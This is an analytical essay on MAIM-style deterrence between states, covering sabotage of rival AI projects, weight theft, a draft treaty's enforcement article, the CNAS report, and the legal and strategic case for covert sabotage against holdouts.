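Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that better defenses could leave deterrence dependent on missiles. A leading AI project could use its own models to find and fix software flaws until even the best state hackers could not get in. Better physical security and surveillance could also make covert sabotage harder. A government might then consider firing on a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced model there, perhaps after the rival had started hiding its work.

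Even imperfect defenses would be enough for this to happen if one frightened government lost its access, or if cyberattacks became too weak to stop one especially alarming project. Missiles also carry a particular risk for China. Delaney notes that, with its long-range DF-41 and DF-5B missiles, China seemingly has no way to launch a strike that the United States would know was not nuclear.

MAIM's proposed solution is to keep projects vulnerable, so that states can use milder attacks, and eventually to rely more on inspections. Both sides would have to accept weak defenses just as AI makes better ones available. AI may help attackers too, but MAIM's stability would still depend on a contest between hackers and defenders whose outcome nobody can predict.

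One reader of Delaney's essay thought China might respond to better American defenses by speeding up its own AI project. Nuclear powers have been very reluctant to strike each other's territory, so this seems at least as likely as a missile strike. In that case there would be no war, but MAIM would have failed and the race would continue.

### Open to sabotage but closed to thieves

MAIM's supporters want rivals to be able to reach each other's AI projects, but weaker security would also make it easier for rivals to steal a model's weights. Delaney argues that these supporters should not want companies to pursue "cybersecurity level 5," the top of a scale for protecting AI models from the most capable states. With weaker security, rivals could see more of each other's work and would have less need for missiles.

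Stealing AI models might reduce the pressure for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could stay competitive by stealing American models, in which case neither country would gain a decisive lead. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments on their article that stealing weights is arguably itself a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between rivals.

Whoever steals a model also gets any dangerous abilities or hidden faults it has, and may run it with fewer precautions. If the model leaks further, terrorists could get it, which *Superintelligence Strategy* particularly aims to prevent. The victim can't easily know why an intruder is there. Arnold writes that there is a fine line between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing secrets to win the race.

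A company could protect its model weights by strictly limiting the data that can leave its computers, while doing little to protect the transformers and cooling outside. This would make theft harder and still leave a rival some way to stop the work. But deep access to the training software is useful for both theft and quiet sabotage, so blocking that access would also prevent some of the mildest attacks. A rival would then have to rely more on attacks that the owner would notice at once.

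Several RAND researchers want to make AI projects harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would also disperse, hide and strengthen AI infrastructure so that a first strike could not succeed. He argues that MAIM depends on keeping a first strike possible, whereas nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to survive one and retaliate.

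Mazarr's plan relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly gains an overwhelming lead. If recursive self-improvement produced such a lead, a well-protected project would be exactly what its rivals feared. The plan's aims also conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. If both countries did this, each would conceal information the other needed for reassurance.

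AI companies have commercial reasons to protect their models, whatever strategists recommend. Governments that want to use the same models for military work will also demand strong security. MAIM's supporters therefore can't count on security staying weak, even if they are right that weak security makes the standoff safer.

### How likely MAIM is to slow AI

Delaney's estimate has three premises:

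1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If the first premise holds, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If the first two hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Delaney describes the product of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, about 25 percent, as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But the second premise already includes a delay of that length, so by his own definitions the chance of the delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down.

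The next table changes one premise at a time.

| Change | Six-month delay | Delay, and the United States backs down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42 percent | 25 percent |
| First premise raised to 90 percent | 54 percent | 32 percent |
| First premise lowered to 40 percent | 24 percent | 14 percent |
| Second premise lowered to 30 percent | 21 percent | 13 percent |
| Third premise raised to 80 percent | 42 percent | 34 percent |

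The 90 percent comes from a reader of the essay, who thought China would try to weaken American AI projects to preserve parity even if it did not fear domination. Another reader thought 70 percent was much too high. He expected Communist Party leaders to find superintelligence outlandish and Chinese technology companies to assure those leaders that they were close behind. He gave no figure, so the 40 percent is only an illustration.

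The probability given for the second premise looks too high. To deprive American developers of six months of computing, a single attack would have to disable about half their chips for a year, or all of them for six months. China could also reach that total through repeated attacks, but it would then have to keep its access and avoid a wider conflict for longer. The 30 percent in the table is a guess, but it shows how much the result depends on this premise.

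Delaney says he treats the premises as largely independent, but he doesn't need that assumption. He states the second and third as conditional on the earlier ones, and conditional probabilities can be multiplied whether or not the events are independent. However, people rarely estimate conditional probabilities carefully. If his figures were instead estimates of how likely each premise was on its own, the chance that all three held could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

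The premises probably affect one another. A striking demonstration of AI's military power could alarm China and make it more willing to attack, which would raise the combined probability. The same demonstration could also make the United States less willing to stop, which would lower it. Delaney notes that China may be less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response. The reader who raised the first premise multiplied his own figures to get about 60 percent, but he called the premises highly correlated. His figure for Chinese attacks also included mild attacks that might not cause a six-month delay.

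The estimate also leaves out deterrence that works without an attack. If the United States expected sabotage and never raced, China would have no reason to attack. The second premise would then be false even though MAIM had succeeded.

Delaney treats whether MAIM will happen and whether it would be good as separate questions. He thinks the second depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much more safety progress researchers could make with extra time, and how people value a future shared by the United States and China. Someone who thinks safe superintelligence is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a serious risk of conflict to get one. Someone more worried about nuclear war could accept all of Delaney's probabilities and still oppose MAIM.

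## Sabotage as a way to enforce a ban on holdouts

Under MAIM, each rival decides for itself when another's AI project has become intolerable. A ban would instead start with a group of states agreeing to limit their own AI work. They would then act against a holdout (a state or project that refuses the limit) or a member that cheats.

Using sabotage to enforce an agreed ban would ease some of the problems critics found in MAIM. The members would publish the rule, so governments would know what they must not do. Members could also share and question evidence before anyone attacked. A state that had given up its own superintelligence project would be more believable when it said it was attacking a danger rather than a competitor. Israel lacked this advantage when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel did not, and the Security Council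 condemned the raid in a resolution that also called on Israel to open its own nuclear plants to inspectors.

### What a draft agreement would permit

Barnett and Scher suggest that a standoff based on sabotage could turn into something much like a negotiated halt if governments took enough steps to make their threats effective. The threats work only if governments can detect a forbidden project and stop it within its breakout time, which is how long it needs to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Governments could improve their chances by letting each other monitor their projects. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Treaty of 1922.

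*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later draft treaty, begins with an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than a trillion trillion calculations. Smaller runs, down to a hundredth of that limit, would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like it.

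Article XII, on enforcement, would let a member take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to try, in breach of the treaty's limits. The target could be a member, a state that never joined or one that had withdrawn. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, disabling particular facilities and military strikes on AI hardware.

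The article sets several conditions:

- Except in an emergency, members must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to take territory or overthrow a government.
- The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop, either at the start or "as soon as security permits".
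- The treaty's Executive Council, which begins with only the United States and China, reviews the action.

Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions. If the council finds that an attack was unjustified, it can call for sanctions on the attacker or recommend Protective Actions against it.

Scher and colleagues say they could have left all this unstated, as similar treaties often do. They spell it out because they think the threat is essential to the treaty and that written limits make abuse less likely. But Article XII lets a member attack without the council's prior approval, so the council's review could come after the data center had been destroyed. Surprise inspections of suspected sites also require the council's consensus, so the United States and China could apparently each block inspections of their own sites. The other country would then have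 to decide whether to attack without an inspection.

### A plan with no agreement behind it

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, considers similar attacks for a different purpose. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, is imminent or already exists. It examines what the United States and China might do at each stage, including when one of them is ahead.

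If China were ahead, the United States could try to sabotage its systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, according to passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes calls missiles and bombs the "final option" and the most dangerous. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg quotes his warning that bombing would cross a threshold neither country has crossed with the other.

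CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, though TechRadar's headline makes this sound like a recommendation to bomb China. CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China about AI. According to a news article quoted by the blogger ludditus in *Look who wants to start another war!*, Stokes also wants American agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such attacks.

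These attacks would not enforce a common rule, because the United States would be stopping China from building AGI while remaining free to build it itself. In the report, Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and that China's AI community is less focused on it than Silicon Valley is, which weakens the case for taking such risks.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls the report evidence that American efforts to contain Chinese technology have turned into "fantasies of force". The newspaper has reason to portray any American proposal this way, but many people in China would probably say the same if the United States sabotaged a Chinese project in the name of a treaty.

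### Two holdouts

How well sabotage could enforce a ban depends heavily on the holdout. The table compares a small state that imports its chips and has no nuclear weapons with a nuclear power that makes its own chips. The entries are judgments based on the weapons cases and on what attacks have done to data centers.

| | Small state with imported chips | Nuclear power with its own chip industry |
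| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Possibly years, if it cannot buy new chips | Probably weeks or months for each attack |
| Discovery | At once if chips are destroyed, with the coalition as the obvious suspect | Also at once for serious damage, with more experts to trace the attacker |
| Likely response | Scatter the remaining chips, look for a protector or bargain | Repair, tighten security, retaliate and perhaps speed up |
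| Risk of war | Fairly low, unless a protector steps in | High |

Suppose the small state has 1,000 H100 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful calculations a second. It could exceed the draft treaty's limit in about a month. A training run a hundred times that limit, closer to those of the leading AI companies, would take about eight years. The state would therefore break the rule long before it built anything close to the most advanced models, and the coalition would have time to warn it, cut off its supplies and negotiate.

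If sabotage then destroyed 800 of the chips and the embargo kept the state from replacing them, the eight years would become forty. If the state could still buy chips, it would lose only the price of the new ones and the time it took to install them. Sabotage could plausibly enforce a ban against a country like this, but most of the enforcement would come from export controls and interdiction.

Better algorithms would erode the coalition's advantage. Scher and colleagues also cite a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. At that rate, three years of progress would shorten the eight-year training run to about three and a half months. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Sabotage would also achieve little if the state had already stolen a powerful model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

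The nuclear power could use its own factories to replace what it lost. If its computing power doubled every year, destroying half of it would set the country back by one year. Saboteurs would have to destroy half every year just to keep the total from growing. Barnett and Scher doubt that anyone could repeat sabotage indefinitely, because the target would strengthen its defenses and the attacker might run out of methods. An attack on the chip factories could cause a longer delay, but it would be hard to hide and would hurt much of the country's economy. A government with nuclear weapons might not treat such an attack as limited.

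The draft treaty mostly avoids this case by assuming that the United States and China both join. A member could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and either handing over its large chip clusters or making them permanently unusable. A nuclear power leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

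They mention stronger measures they left out of the draft, including mutual off switches and chip licenses that several countries would have to renew. Members could also put important data centers in third countries that could seize them. These measures look more promising than sabotage against a nuclear power because the country would have agreed to them before the dispute began. But a government planning to leave would still have time to look for a way around them.

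Some countries fall between the two examples. Russia relies on foreign chips, so an attack could delay it for a long time, but the attack would still be very dangerous because Russia has nuclear weapons. North Korea is poor and has few sources of chips, but it also has nuclear weapons, and American agents could not get malware into its nuclear program. How long a delay would last depends largely on the holdout's access to new chips, while the risk of war depends more on its ability to retaliate.

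### The legal position

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. It makes exceptions when the Security Council authorizes force and when a state defends itself "if an armed attack occurs". The draft treaty relies on self-defense, on the grounds that superintelligence would threaten everyone and might arrive too fast for states to wait.

That stretches the self-defense exception a long way. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but far fewer accept it when the danger has yet to take shape. Israel also claimed self-defense after the Osirak raid, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. A training run resembles an armed attack even less than a reactor built to make plutonium would, unless the AI is about to cause mass harm.

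The members' promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression would not solve this problem, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. Even between members, the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, and lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent in advance to future attacks on its territory.

Using malware instead of bombs does not necessarily avoid international law's ban on the use of force. The main guide is the *Tallinn Manual* (second edition, 2017), a nonbinding work by legal experts whom NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia brought together. It treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. Malware that burned out a data center's chips would probably qualify. Some of the experts thought Stuxnet was serious enough to be an armed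 attack, which would have given Iran a right to defend itself.

Corrupting a training run without breaking any equipment is harder to classify, and the experts disagreed about operations that only alter or delete data. Such an operation could still violate the rule of non-intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another on matters each may decide for itself. A country outside the treaty is generally free to set its own AI policy, so corrupting its training run to force it to change that policy could count as this kind of coercion. The International Court of Justice applied the rule against the United States in 1986 for supporting rebels in Nicaragua.

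International law allows states to do more against a member of the ban that cheats than against a holdout. A state may respond to another's illegal act with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal themselves. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out widely accepted conditions for them. Countermeasures may not involve force, and they must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. A state should normally demand that the other comply before taking them, and must stop once the other does.

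Cheating on a disarmament treaty can count as an injury to every other member, because each accepted the limits on condition that the rest did too. The same reasoning could apply to an AI treaty, in which case its members might lawfully corrupt a cheating member's training run, especially if the developer could later restart from a clean checkpoint. This reasoning would not justify sabotaging a state that never joined, because that state would not have broken the treaty.

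The Security Council could fill that gap by declaring a holdout's project a threat to international peace. It could then impose sanctions that bind every country, or authorize force. If the United States and China both supported the ban, these measures might work against a small state, though Russia, Britain or France could still veto them. They would not work against any of those five countries, since each could veto action against itself.

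### Secrecy inside an open agreement

A state that claims self-defense must report its actions to the Security Council immediately. A state must normally make a demand before taking countermeasures, and the draft treaty requires a public statement. A state that sabotaged a holdout's project and denied doing so would meet none of these requirements.

Permanent secrecy would also undermine the treaty in practice. If a training run failed mysteriously, other governments thinking of breaking the limit would not learn that anyone had enforced it. Members could not judge whether the evidence was sound or the damage proportionate. Neither China nor the United States could tell whether the other's sabotage was meant to uphold the treaty or to slow a competitor, since the same malware would serve either purpose. Their suspicion of each other could destroy the treaty, because they would be its main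 enforcers and the members most able to break it.

A history of secret attacks would make accidental failures suspicious too. Large training runs often break down, and a member whose run had failed could blame the coalition as an excuse to withdraw. The coalition's denial would be hard to believe if its members had lied about earlier attacks.

The draft requires a statement "as soon as security permits", so a government could delay for years by claiming that disclosure would endanger its spies or reveal a flaw it still wanted to exploit. A fixed deadline would be harder to abuse. Scher and colleagues also encourage members to help detect dangerous projects in non-member countries but don't oblige them to, so a member might attack based on intelligence it had shared with nobody else.

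### The case for covert action

The case for covert action is strongest if the evidence is good, sanctions have failed and the holdout's project could kill people everywhere. The coalition would then have to let the project continue, bomb it or sabotage it. Corrupting a training run need not injure anyone or cut off a city's electricity, and the developer can usually undo the damage. Bombing could kill workers and put the holdout's leader under pressure to strike back. Years of broad sanctions can also harm ordinary people more than destroying a few thousand chips would.

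Secrecy could also make it easier for the leader to give in, as it seems to have done for Qaddafi in Libya. Stokes lends this argument some support, writing that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in TechRadar). According to Dir.bg, he reasons that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal behavior short of war. But that acceptance comes mostly from spying and limited disruption, and might not extend to an attack on a project that a government considered vital.

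Sabotage may be used in addition to bombing, as eventually happened in Iraq and Iran, or in place of negotiation, whereas this argument compares it only with bombing. Because a secret attack has milder consequences for the attacker than an open one, a government might use it sooner and on weaker evidence. Iran reduced inspections after attacks on its program and its scientists, and an AI holdout could do the same, which would make it harder for the coalition to tell whether the danger had passed.

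A coalition could keep some of the advantages of covert action without hiding it permanently. It could privately show the holdout its evidence and give it time to stop, as Britain did with Libya. If that failed, a small group of members could review a plan for sabotage, keep the attack secret while it was under way, and explain it to the other members by a fixed date. The holdout's leader might still prefer to say nothing in public. The warning would give the holdout time to protect itself, and a member friendly to it could leak the plan. Those risks may be acceptable against a small state that cannot replace its chips. A nuclear power would have more ways to use the warning, and a careful review would do little to stop it from retaliating.
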